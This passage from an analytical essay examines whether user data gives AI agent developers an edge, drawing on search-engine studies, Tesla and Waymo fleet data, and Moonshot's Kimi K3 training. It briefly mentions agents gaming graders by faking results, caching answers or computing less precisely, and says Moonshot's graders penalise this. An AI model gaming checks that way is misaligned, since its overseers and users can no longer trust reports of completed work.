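The same formula appears in other fields. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, traces it to earlier work on debugging, assembly and repair, and argues that the shape of a learning curve mostly reflects how often different situations occur, not how the learner works. Experiments with neural networks support this only in part. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes networks trained on artificial data in which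 simple features combine into more complex ones. When the networks sorted examples into categories, their errors eventually fell at the rate in the formula, but only after a long initial phase. When they predicted the next token, as language models do, the frequencies of the features did not affect the eventual rate. The formula therefore describes what a log contains better than it describes what a language model learns from that log.

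### What search engines gained from more data

The best measurements of how user data affects performance on rare cases come from search engines. They record which results people click after each query and use those clicks to rank the results for the next person who enters it.

*How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with Cliqz, a small search engine. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and answered the same 5,000 queries with 12 different amounts of user data, from 0.1% of its records to all of them. People then rated a sample of the results without knowing which search engine had produced them.

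For the most common 5% of queries, the results stopped improving once Cliqz used about 20% of its data. For the others, they were still improving when it used all of its data. Each of these rarer queries came up only about once a week, but together they made up 74% of searches. Cliqz also matched Google on common queries and did much worse on rare ones, as the coverage argument would predict.

Klein and colleagues could not tell whether more data would have closed the gap with Google, because Google's algorithm may handle rare queries better. But their method probably understates the value of data. They did not retrain the algorithm on the smaller datasets, and they scaled every count down evenly, whereas a search engine with less data would also have noisier data.

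Studies of larger search engines have found smaller effects. He, Kannan and colleagues, in *Scale Effects in Web Search*, used the logs of two of them. Click-through rates were around 20 percentage points higher for common queries than for rare ones, but common queries may also be easier to answer. So they followed about 18,000 queries that had been rare and then became moderately popular. Over roughly the first 1,000 clicks, the click-through rate rose by only about two points, from around 70%. Comparisons of agents on common and rare tasks would have the same problem, since agents may do better on common tasks because those tasks are easier.

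A gain of two points may still matter in a close contest. He and colleagues give the example of a new rival that reaches 60% with no user data while the established companies reach 70%. Two or three points would then be 20% to 30% of the gap. But they also think a major improvement in algorithms could outweigh the larger company's advantage in data.

The smallest and most recent estimate comes from *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026), which followed 43,991 queries that were new to Microsoft's Bing. Because people who search for a news event on the first day differ from those who search a month later, the paper counted only the changes in clicks that came from Bing putting a different result at the top. Each doubling of past searches raised the share of people who clicked the top result by roughly half a percentage point. Access to all of Google's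 data would raise Bing's overall rate from 23.5% to 24.8%, which had almost no effect on market shares in the paper's simulations.

Bing also has a long tail of rare queries. Those entered fewer than 100 times in a year made up 38.7% of its searches. However, Allcott and colleagues describe this part of their work as more speculative than the rest. It extrapolates from new queries, few of which ever become very popular, and it assumes that more data can affect clicks only by changing which results appear and in what order.

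These findings are compatible if search improves with each doubling of usage data. Bing has about a tenth of the American desktop market, so it is only about three doublings behind Google, while Cliqz was many more behind. In a trial in China that Klein and colleagues cite, another smaller company lost access to the market leader's search suggestions, and people clicked on its own suggestions 4.6% less often.

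*Complementarities in learning from data* (Schäfer and Sapi, 2023) used Yahoo's data to find that a search engine learns faster from its users as a group when it has more data about each of them. Its advantage may therefore depend on more than the total number of searches. An agent's developer might likewise learn more from a year of one programmer's sessions than from the same number of sessions spread across many programmers, because the longer record shows which odd requests are habits and which are new problems.

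Usage data suits search well because a click nearly gives the answer, which the search engine can store for the next person. If an agent fails to fix the gift-card bug, the developer learns from the session that the bug exists, but not how to fix it. However, mistakes matter more for agents, because a person can scroll past a bad search result, while a bad repair to the checkout could lose the shop its orders for the day.

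### Work that users keep to themselves

The formula assumes that sessions are a random sample of the work people need done. In practice, users stop giving an agent tasks it fails at, so the logs contain the fewest examples of the work the agent most needs to practise.

Suppose programmers have 100,000 jobs to do, of which 100 involve moving a shop to a new payment provider. They give the agent half of the ordinary jobs but, after some bad experiences, only one of the 100 moves. Anyone who used the agent's log to estimate demand for such moves would then find one in about 50,000 sessions, when the true rate is one in 1,000 jobs, and would underestimate demand fiftyfold.

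In a conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra describes a similar effect when discussing a proposal to measure AI progress by the share of open GitHub issues that AI resolves instead of people. She says that once AI can handle one type of issue, people will use it for all issues of that type, and the issues still open will be the ones it cannot solve. People choosing tasks for an agent this way would fill its logs with work it already does well.

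Users do give agents some difficult work. Current agents failed more often than not on tasks that Lu and colleagues rebuilt from real coding sessions, although in those sessions a programmer had stayed to help until there was finished code to test against. People also try harder tasks as agents improve, and they probably take the hardest ones to whichever agent they think is best. A session with a leading developer's agent may therefore be more informative than one with a rival's, an advantage that the number of sessions does not measure.

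Other gaps come from who the users are. OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub leave most business customers out of the usage data, so it lacks unusual work inside large organisations even when the companies' agents do that work. More sessions of one kind of work also do not help with another kind. Reed doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would contribute most to Ukraine's war effort. More coding sessions would not supply that data, and a few hundred users in a new industry could add more coverage than a million more programmers using a coding agent.

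Paid testers can try an agent on jobs that customers won't give it. For example, a developer can ask a programmer to have the agent do 50 switches from one payment provider to another on copies of real shops, where failure does no harm. The developer must first know that such switches are common, but it could learn this by asking programmers which jobs they still do themselves.

### From a seen case to a learned one

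Hutter's imaginary learner masters a case by seeing it once. Novikov adds a probability *w* that the learner masters an unlearned situation when it comes up, and a probability *u* that it loses one it had already mastered. The share of use that the learner can handle then approaches a ceiling of

*w*/(*w* + *u*)

If *w* is 50% and *u* is 5%, the ceiling is about 91%, however many sessions the agent sees. With no forgetting there is no ceiling, but a low *w* still increases the number of sessions needed. An agent that masters a new situation one time in ten needs ten times as many sessions to reach the same coverage as one that masters it every time.

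For agents, *w* may be very low, since Wu and colleagues could turn only about 1% of recorded sessions into practice tasks. If the usable sessions were a random 1%, a million recorded sessions would cover only as much as 10,000 usable ones. With *s* = 1.5, the unseen share would be 4.4% instead of 0.94%. The real loss is probably greater, because sessions that depend on live services are among the hardest to rebuild, and many unusual problems arise in those sessions.

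Logs also supply each situation only as often as it occurs. If the gift-card bug appears once in 100,000 sessions, a developer would have to wait for 6.4 million sessions to see it 64 times. A developer who has seen it once and recreated it can have an agent attempt it 64 times the same afternoon. An agent's practice doesn't need to match the frequencies of real use, and it should include rare situations more often than they occur.

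### Finding the gaps without many users

The coverage argument is strongest if an agent has to practise each situation separately. Suppose situations come in groups of ten, all about equally common, and an agent that learns one can handle the other nine. Each group then turns up ten times as often as any of its members, so the unseen share after *N* sessions is the same as it would be after 10*N* sessions without this generalisation. A training method that improves generalisation this much increases coverage as much as having ten times the users, and a rival can develop one without those users.

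Search engines already benefit from this kind of overlap. He et al. found that both search engines gave excellent results for "Pasadena Ethiopian Restaurant" apparently the first time anyone entered it, because people had often searched for its parts. Grouping queries that led to clicks on similar pages reduced about 1.1 billion different queries to about 118 million different intentions. Only about 10% of queries then had fewer than 1,000 relevant examples. But the grouping relied on clicks, and the links between queries became much sparser when the researchers used less data. Data from more users therefore still helped the search engine match queries to similar ones it already had data on.

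An agent can also recognise familiar problems from pretraining, which teaches it a great deal about gift cards and currencies before it meets any users. Reed and Greenblatt disagree about how far this carries over to new work. The Forethought essay's conclusions are more tentative here than those about future learning methods. Davidson thinks generalisation from reinforcement learning still seems fairly limited, and that unless this changes, developers may have to build environments for most parts of AI research.

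Developers can also find rare situations by asking people who have dealt with them. A bookkeeper who has handled 2,000 tasks a year for 20 years has handled 40,000, and is likely to remember the strangest. Ten such bookkeepers have handled 400,000. An interview takes a few hours and focuses on the rare cases, although people forget some of them.

Recordings don't depend on what people remember about their work. If 1,000 people recorded their work for four months, as Davidson suggests, and each did five tasks a day, the developer would have about 400,000 tasks in that job. With *s* = 1.5, about 1.3% of the work would still be unseen. Unlike usage logs, the recordings would include tasks that nobody would trust to an agent. They would miss some tasks that come up only at certain times of year, such as preparing the annual accounts, unless the developer chose the months carefully. Davidson expects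 AI to take longer to learn skills specific to one role, because it would have to shadow the one person who does that job.

AI models can generate variations of a known situation with very little compute. Given the original discount bug, a model can easily generate cases such as opening the checkout in two tabs, pressing the back button, using an expired code or refunding half an order. Many rare situations are unusual combinations of ordinary parts, like the search for an Ethiopian restaurant, and a model can generate these without any logs.

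A model is much less likely to produce a part it has never encountered. Suppose the shop's payment provider sends a second confirmation whenever the first gets a slow reply, and its documentation does not mention this. If the model never includes this behavior in its tasks, generating more variations will not reveal the problem. If situations the model leaves out make up 2% of real use, AI-written tasks can cover at most 98%, while coverage from logs has no fixed limit. In the *s* = 1.5 example, logs alone would need about 100,000 sessions to cover more than AI-written tasks. A developer that used both would need the logs only for the missing 2%.

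New situations also keep appearing. He and colleagues cite a 2007 Google report that 20% to 25% of each day's queries had not appeared in the previous month. If the payment provider changes its software next week and introduces a new fault, no expert will remember it and no older recording will contain it. Somebody has to run into it first, though it need not be one of the developer's customers. Once a single shop has reported the second confirmation, a model can write a thousand tasks around it, and the next hundred reports of the same fault will add very little.

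## What self-driving cars show about fleet data and simulation

Self-driving cars are the longest-running test of the data flywheel. Tesla trains its driving software on recordings from customers' cars. Alphabet's Waymo has a much smaller fleet with more sensors on each car, and it relies heavily on simulation. Waymo still launched a driverless taxi service before Tesla, so the company with the most real-world data does not always win.

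Tesla has access to far more driving data than Waymo. Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu* puts Tesla's customer fleet at about 7 million cars. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, says in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) that the fleet produces the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 130 million miles a day. Lambert's *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove an average of 3.9 million miles a week without a human driver in the second quarter of 2026, or about 560,000 miles a day.

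An event that happens once in 10 million miles would occur about 13 times a day in Tesla's fleet and about once every 18 days in Waymo's. Tesla could collect 1,000 examples in 11 weeks if its software caught every one. Waymo would need 49 years, so it has to create most of its examples.

### How Tesla selects clips

Most driving is uneventful, and Elluswamy says the fleet produces far more data than Tesla could store. The company therefore has to find the useful moments while the recordings are still in the cars. Karpathy's *System and method for obtaining training data* (2025), a Tesla patent first filed in 2018, describes one way to do this, using the example of software that has trouble recognising the exit of a tunnel.

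Engineers start with a small set of pictures, perhaps 100 or 1,000, some of which show tunnel exits. They run these through the driving network and take the output of one of its middle layers, which is a compressed description of the scene. They then train a small program, called a trigger classifier, to recognise tunnel exits from that output. The classifier needs little computing power because the car already computes this output to drive.

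Tesla can send the classifier to its cars over the air without changing the software that drives them. The classifier scores the camera images, and the car saves a scene if the score is high enough. Engineers can add conditions, such as saving at most one scene every 30 minutes or saving only scenes in which the driver has just switched off automated driving. The car uploads the images with details such as its speed, steering and braking. People or software label the images, and Tesla trains a new driving network on the enlarged dataset.

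Rare scenes still require a lot of checking. If a scene appears in one image in a million, and the classifier wrongly picks out one in 10,000, about 99% of the uploads will be mistakes. The method also works only for situations engineers already know about. Elluswamy describes another trigger that can find unexpected situations by comparing what the network predicted with what happened and keeping the clips where they differ.

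In 2021, Tesla gave an early example of how quickly fleet data can be collected and labelled. After snow from a snowplough covered a car's cameras, Tesla searched its fleet for other clips with poor visibility. It collected and automatically labelled nearly 10,000 in less than a week, according to 42how's *Tesla's AI Day from the perspective of a layperson* (2021). Tesla's engineers said the same work could take several months by hand.

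### How a recorded drive becomes a simulation

The simplest way to test new software on a recorded drive is to replay the recording and compare the software's choices with the driver's. Engineers call this open-loop testing. The recorded traffic does not respond to the software, so if the software brakes earlier than the human did, the car behind will carry on as before and drive through the simulated car. In closed-loop testing, the software's actions affect what happens next.

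*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a closed-loop simulator at Waymo. Each simulation starts from a recorded scene, reduced to the shape of the road, the traffic lights and the movements of nearby road users. The software being tested then controls Waymo's car for 30 seconds. Ten times a second, it generates 128 possible paths and has the car follow one that is close to the others, with an adjustable preference for making progress. Some of the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Models trained to imitate real road users control the rest, which can therefore slow down or give way.

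Waymo also trains its driving software in simulation. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes two loops. In the inner loop, the software trains in simulation through reinforcement learning, and a separate model called the Critic scores its driving. The outer loop starts with recordings of driverless trips on real roads. The Critic identifies poor driving in the recordings, other software generates better responses to the same situations, and the driving software trains on those responses. Waymo tests the new version in simulation before releasing it.

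Tesla's simulator generates video from all eight of a car's cameras at once. Tesla's driving network learns to choose an action from camera video, while the simulator uses a network trained to predict what the cameras will record after a given action. Elluswamy points out that the simulator's network can learn from bad driving as well as good, so almost any recording is useful. Tesla can go back to a year-old failure, such as a car passing too close to a pedestrian, and see whether its latest software does better. It can also alter a recording so that another car cuts across the road.

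Both companies can now simulate things that their cars have never recorded. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model, which is built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's model for generating interactive video worlds. A simulation can start with a real event and continue with generated images and lidar (laser distance) readings. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* explains that engineers can change the weather, the road layout or the behaviour of other drivers, and can turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

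Genie 3 was trained on a huge and varied collection of videos, so Waymo no longer depends entirely on its own fleet for examples of rare events. This counts against the idea that only the largest fleet can cover such events. However, Waymo published no benchmark results with the announcement, and a realistic video of a rare event may still get the physics or people's reactions wrong.

### What more driving data bought

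Baniodeh and colleagues also measured how Waymo's models improve with scale. They used 447,000 hours (5.6 million miles) of driving by people employed to drive Waymo's cars, and no recordings of the software driving. Tesla's fleet produces that many hours of driving in less than three hours.

The experimenters trained 84 models to predict how Waymo's car and other road users would move over the next 11 seconds. They varied the size of the model, the number of training examples and the computing power, then worked out the best combination for each computing budget *C*:

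best model size ∝ *C*^0.63

best number of examples ∝ *C*^0.44

A developer with ten times as much computing power should use a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same computing budget, the best driving models were about 50 times smaller than the best language models, so they needed far more data for their size. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest this is partly because so much driving consists of simple actions, such as going straight, that models need a lot of data to learn the less common ones.

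These results suggest that Waymo has enough ordinary driving data. If 5.6 million miles is about the right amount for the largest models in the study, a model trained with a thousand times as much computing power would need about 117 million miles. That is less than half of what Waymo's cars have driven without a human driver. The trend may not continue that far, but a company in Waymo's position probably gains little from another hundred million miles of ordinary traffic.

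Better predictions also led to better driving in the closed-loop simulator. Baniodeh and colleagues counted a failure whenever the software caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell as the computing budget grew. This matters because models that imitate recordings well do not always drive well, a problem Elluswamy also describes. But the study increased model size, data and computing power together, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from data. The gains also seemed to be approaching a limit, perhaps because the dataset was too small or the models received only a simplified description of each scene.

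Another experiment in the study comes closer to measuring the marginal value of data. The researchers trained some models only on the movements of other road users, then tested how well they predicted the movements of Waymo's own car. Ten miles of observing others helped about as much as two or three miles of recordings from the car itself. Observations of other drivers are therefore a useful substitute for recordings of Waymo's own driving, but Waymo's cars collected all of them, and the ratio might be worse with data from elsewhere.

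The choice of data matters as well as the amount. Baniodeh and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which other researchers used 30,000 hours of driving and found that performance improved as a power law with the amount of data. Including more examples of rare situations also brought significant gains. This supports both Tesla's selection of clips and Waymo's use of simulation to make rare situations more common in training.

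### Where the two companies stand

The table's figures come from Sacra, Lambert, Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026), Juurikas's *Tesla Robotaxi passes 2.4 million paid miles* (2026) and DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a short Chinese report on Tesla's first driverless safety figures. The companies publish at different times, so their figures are from different dates.

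| Measure | Tesla | Waymo | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars that can supply data | About 7 million customer cars | 3,500 robotaxis, June 2026 | Sacra; Axios |
| Total driverless miles | About 3.1 million by 18 October | 271.3 million by the end of June | DoNews; Lambert |
| Driverless miles a week | 558,000 in its best week, as of October | 3.9 million on average, April to June | Lambert |
| Cities | 7, October | 11, June | DoNews; Axios |
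| Paid service | 2.4 million paid miles in total by July | Over 500,000 paid trips a week, June | Juurikas; Axios |

In early December, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the total may include trips with a human supervisor in the car. If it doesn't, Tesla's cars must have averaged about 1.1 million driverless miles a week after mid-October, nearly twice their best week until then. That is possible because the service was growing quickly. But at least 2 million of the paid miles Tesla had recorded by July were supervised, and including those would make the total much easier to reach.

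Tesla's unsupervised robotaxi mileage has grown quickly. Tesla reported a total of 380,000 miles in late July, according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026). The total had reached a million by early September, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*, and it roughly tripled in the next six weeks. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 and did not reach a million driverless miles until January 2023. It took another 18 months to reach 25 million, Carrier Management (2025) reports.

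In the week ending 18 October, Tesla drove 438,000 driverless miles in Austin, up 30% from the week before. Waymo had averaged 406,000 a week there. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the race "was never a real contest". Lambert points out that Musk was comparing Tesla's best week with Waymo's average for the spring, and that Waymo drove about seven times as far nationally. Waymo was also still expanding, and in October it announced that it was adding nearly 250 square miles to its service in five areas, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

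Miles driven measure the size of a service, not how well its software drives. Waymo estimates that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. In September, Waymo (2026) also estimated that its cars had prevented 841 injury crashes across 270 million miles, or about 3.1 per million miles.

Tesla reported no injuries and no airbag deployments in its first 3.1 million driverless miles. It estimated that human drivers would have had nine crashes with injuries over the same distance, so it claims to have prevented about 2.9 per million miles, almost the same rate as Waymo. If the estimate suits the roads where the cars drive, this is strong evidence that they are safer than human drivers. But luck could have played a part, and the result is consistent with a true injury rate of up to a third of the human one, so it cannot show whether Tesla or Waymo is safer.

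Other reports are less favourable to Tesla. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) covers eight crashes in the first two months of service for Tesla's new robotaxi, the Cybercab. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, the four crashes in driverless service happened at about 5 miles an hour or less, and both crashes that caused injuries happened during tests with a driver aboard.

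Motorhead (2026), a newsletter writer and critic of Tesla, argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that Tesla's software is getting less safe, because crashes involving both the robotaxis and the supervised software in customers' cars have grown faster than the miles driven. If that is right, it is some evidence against the flywheel, because the software should improve as the fleet supplies more data. Customers are also using the software more in cities, where driving is harder, which may explain part of the increase.

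Waymo has had problems too. One of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, and the US road safety regulator is investigating more than 3,000 Waymo vehicles, according to Finviz's *Tesla Robotaxi rival Waymo now operates in 10 cities*.

### The "false summit"

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) argues that gradually improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone is a "false summit". According to Waymo, only a system designed to be driverless, and then made more robust by driving without a person in the car, can safely become fully autonomous. The article does not name Tesla, but Lambert's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (2026) observes that the gradual approach is Tesla's strategy.

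Waymo argues that human supervision hides some of the situations its software needs to learn from. If a car hesitates at a busy junction, a supervising driver might press the accelerator after two seconds, so the recording would never show what the software or the impatient drivers behind it would have done after ten. This argument supports collecting the right kind of data more than it supports collecting the most data. Waymo's driverless miles are on-policy, meaning they record the consequences of its software's own decisions, while most of Tesla's clips show what a person did or prevented.

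The argument has limits, because Waymo's cars had to become good enough to drive alone before they could collect driverless miles. Waymo says it used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers. By 2018 it had driven 10 million miles on public roads and nearly 7 billion in simulation, according to Waymo's *Where the next 10 million miles will take us* (2018). Human driving, simulation and supervised tests were therefore enough to make driverless service possible, even if improving it afterwards required driverless miles. Waymo also has a commercial reason to stress the value of driverless miles, since it has far more of them than Tesla.

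Tesla's best reply is that its cars now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, using software that grew out of driver assistance. This shows that a driver-assistance system can become driverless, but Waymo's claim was that it could never do so safely.

Elluswamy argues for Tesla's approach partly on the grounds that human driving preferences are hard to write as rules. A car may have to enter the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, and he thinks engineers would struggle to specify when this is worthwhile, or how early a car should brake to be both comfortable and quick. Millions of drivers make these choices every day, and a network can learn from them. Tesla therefore uses a single network to turn camera images into steering and acceleration. Waymo objects in its article that the decisions of such a network are hard to understand, and says that a separate system checks every path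 before its own cars follow it.

### Why neither company's record isolates the value of data

Tesla's huge fleet was not enough to put it first, and Waymo built a large driverless service without a fleet that size. But the companies differ in so many other ways that their records cannot show how much fleet data helps.

Waymo's cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, while Tesla's driving software uses only cameras. Lidar measures the distance to a pedestrian directly, but Tesla's network has to learn to estimate it from images. Waymo also gives its cars detailed maps of each area so the software can focus on what has changed, while Tesla does without such maps. Tesla may therefore be using fleet data to replace equipment and mapping that Waymo pays for. If so, the data could be very valuable even though Tesla started its driverless service later, because it lets the company use cheaper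 cars and enter new cities with less work.

Waymo also benefits from data that no fleet collected. It trained part of its system with Google's Gemini models, which learned about the world from other sources. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. The car's sensors might show room to pass, but the model can suggest turning around. Similarly, most human drivers have never encountered a burning car but know to avoid one from what they have learned elsewhere.

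Remote help also complicates the comparison. Waymo's cars can ask people at a support centre for advice in difficult situations, according to Sacra's *Waymo Leads in Rider-Only Robotaxis*. Motorhead found five interventions by remote operators in the crash reports for Tesla's robotaxis. Two cars could cover the same number of driverless miles, but one that gets help once every 10,000 miles would be much more capable than one that gets it once every 100.

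The companies also started at different times. Waymo began in 2009 as a Google project and had to invent much of what it needed. When Tesla removed the driver from its robotaxis in 2026, it could use better AI methods and chips, so its fleet may not explain its faster start. Finally, the number of driverless miles depends on what risks a company will accept and what regulators allow, so a more cautious company with equally good software would have driven fewer. Kothari notes that most of Tesla's robotaxis operate in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions than other states.

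### What carries over to software agents

Tesla's selection methods would work well for agents. A developer could take a few sessions in which a payment provider sent a second confirmation, train a classifier to recognise them, and use it to search millions of other sessions for the same problem. It could also keep old failures as tests for each new agent, as Tesla does with the pedestrian case.

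Both fields also have trouble simulating people. A car trained with simulated drivers who always give way would learn to be too aggressive, much as an agent trained with a lenient user simulator is rewarded for bad repairs.

But much of an agent's environment is far easier to reproduce than a street. Srikanth Thirumalai, who oversees the software in Waymo's cars, told Axios that physical AI has no way to "reboot or reload or refresh" after a mistake (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Even the best driving simulator only predicts what would happen on a real street, whereas an agent's developer can easily restore an exact copy of the shop's code. Real use should therefore matter less for coding agents than for cars, except when the agents' actions affect the outside world, such as sending a refund to a customer.

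Driving data also includes complete human demonstrations of the task, which most usage logs lack. Whenever a person drives a Tesla, the car can record what its cameras saw and how the driver steered, braked and accelerated, even when its self-driving software is switched off. An agent's usage log mostly records what the agent did, so it is more like the data from Waymo's driverless miles. The closest equivalent to Tesla's data is a recording of a person using a computer, such as those Meta made of its employees. The success of Tesla's fleet would therefore be better evidence for buying such recordings than for collecting logs.

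The goal of driving is also unusually stable. Nearly every passenger wants to arrive safely, comfortably and without delay, so developers can still use a clip from 2021 to train a car to follow a snowplough. Users ask agents for thousands of different things, and a good result for one user may be wrong for another, so each agent session applies to a smaller share of future work and developers need many more kinds of grader. Real usage data is therefore more important for learning what people want, but an archive of sessions may go out of date faster than an archive of driving.

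Finally, mistakes usually do less harm in software than on the road. Waymo spent more than a decade improving its cars before it could offer public rides without a driver. A coding agent can be useful even if it often fails, because the programmer can reject a bad repair before it reaches customers. A new company can therefore start recording its agent's own decisions as soon as it has users, even if the agent is less reliable than the market leader's.

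## How developers without large user bases reached the frontier

The companies with the most users do not always have the best agents, which suggests that agents do not become capable mainly through use. Meta is the clearest example. Billions of people use Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, but in November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Meta's Muse Wonder model 44 points on its general index of AI capability, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup with far fewer users, had reached 55 in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

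### Users and scores

Companies rarely publish comparable user counts for their agents alone, so the table can only compare the overall reach of their products. The ChatGPT figure comes from Cox. The October results come from Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) and Schock's *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (2026), and the November results come from Artificial Analysis.

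| Developer | Reach | Result on the index, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Claude chatbot and a popular coding agent, Claude Code | Claude Fable 5.2: 65, first in November |
| OpenAI | More than 900 million ChatGPT users | GPT-6.2 Astra: second in November |
| Google | Hundreds of millions of people using its documents and spreadsheets | Gemini 4 Neon: third in November |
| Moonshot AI | Its own chatbot, office agent and coding agent | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 55 in October |
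| DeepSeek | A chatbot, and an API for software developers | V4.1-Flash: below Kimi K3.1 Pro in October |
| Meta | Billions of people using its social apps | Muse Wonder: 44 in November |

Artificial Analysis index scores from different months may not be comparable. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, scored 57 in July and 44 in October, presumably because Artificial Analysis had made the index harder. On the newer scale, Muse Wonder only matched Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released three months earlier.

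Meta's result is weaker evidence than it looks. Artificial Analysis tested Muse Wonder, not the stronger Muse Wonder Full. More importantly, Meta's users mostly read posts and send messages, so their activity records contain hardly any examples of an agent doing a job. Meta started recording its own employees' screens to get such examples. Meta's score therefore shows that an enormous audience for other products doesn't produce a leading agent, but it is weak evidence of how much agent sessions are worth.

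OpenAI and Google have huge user bases and leading models, so user numbers and capability are somewhat correlated. But both companies also have far more money than Moonshot, and six developers are too few to separate the effect of money from the effect of users.

### How close the newcomers came

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and reported that it trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but beat one or both of them on several agent tests (*Kimi K3*, 2026).

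| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 88.3 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
| SWE Marathon (long programming tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Toolathlon-Verified (use of many tools) | 73.2 | 77.9 | 74.9 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work, Elo rating) | 1668 | 1760 | 1748 |

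Moonshot chose these tests and often ran different models in different agent software, so small gaps mean little. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) provides more convincing results from office tasks that the firm keeps private. Kimi K3 had an Elo rating of 1543, behind only Fable 5 at 1574. On the usual Elo scale, Fable 5 would win about 54% of direct comparisons. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.6, was rated 816. However, K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8.

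Other open models have come close to closed ones. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports 74.2% on a newer version of DeepSWE, compared with 74.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 73.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a 375-billion-parameter model that beat two versions of GPT-5.6 on a test of banking tasks but did much worse than the closed models on expert-level science.

The gap is wider in some kinds of work. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a long security test in which Kimi K3 finished one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance from them.

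K3's weaknesses are what one would expect if usage data mainly improves an agent's fit to its users. Artificial Analysis rated K3 close to Fable 5 for the quality of its analysis but well below GPT-5.6 Sol for presentation. Moonshot admits to a "noticeable gap in user experience" and warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions when a request is ambiguous. At the online shop, it might rewrite the whole checkout when the programmer wanted a small repair. However, Moonshot attributes the unexpected decisions to training K3 mostly on long, difficult tasks.

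### How Moonshot made its practice material

Moonshot AI has been generating its own agent tasks since at least 2025. *Kimi Researcher* explains that good agent data was scarce, so the company designed tasks that were impossible or very slow to do without a particular tool. For example, an agent might have to total the discounts on 10,000 orders, which is easy with a short program but not by reading the orders one at a time. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a larger pipeline for synthesising agent data, followed by RL in real and artificial environments.

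Kimi K3's training was on a much larger scale. The newsletter writer codepointer reports in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that training and evaluation used 51,219,741 sandboxes, started from 1,505,678 images. An image is a saved set of files and software, such as the shop's code with the discount bug still in it. Each image was used to start about 34 sandboxes on average.

Moonshot could hardly have bought tasks on that scale. At the mid-2026 price of $5,000 for a decent coding task, 1.5 million tasks would cost about $7.5 billion. Several images may belong to one task, and some images were only for evaluation, but software must still have produced a large share of them.

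Running so many sandboxes is itself a problem. A sandbox can spend about 98% of its time waiting for the model to generate its next step. Moonshot's system can pause a waiting sandbox in 133 milliseconds and resume it in 49, and a paused sandbox uses no processor time or memory. The system can also copy a finished sandbox, so a grader could put test orders through the repaired checkout without changing the original.

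The graders Moonshot used to train K3 check for cheating. Web development attempts score zero if the project fails to build or the agent fakes the result. In tasks that involve writing fast code for AI chips, the graders compare the agent's code with expert implementations and penalise tricks such as storing the answers to earlier inputs or calculating less precisely. K3's training therefore still drew on expert work that was paid for or published, even where no expert graded the individual attempts.

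Moonshot used RL to train nine versions of the model, one for each combination of three fields (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of effort. It varied the agent software between groups of tasks and included rivals' products such as Claude Code and Codex, which should make the model less dependent on one set of tools. It then combined the nine versions into one model.

Moonshot tested K3 on office work using internal tests based on patterns and difficulties that recurred when real users worked with agents. Neither Moonshot's announcement nor codepointer's article mentions training on usage logs, although the article covers only part of the technical report.

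Usage logs could have played a larger role in K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with more post-training. It scored 11 points higher than K3, and Franzen reports particularly large improvements in work that requires repeated coding, debugging and revision. By then Moonshot had three months of K3 sessions it could have trained on, but the improvements could also have come from building harder environments.

### DeepSeek's specialists

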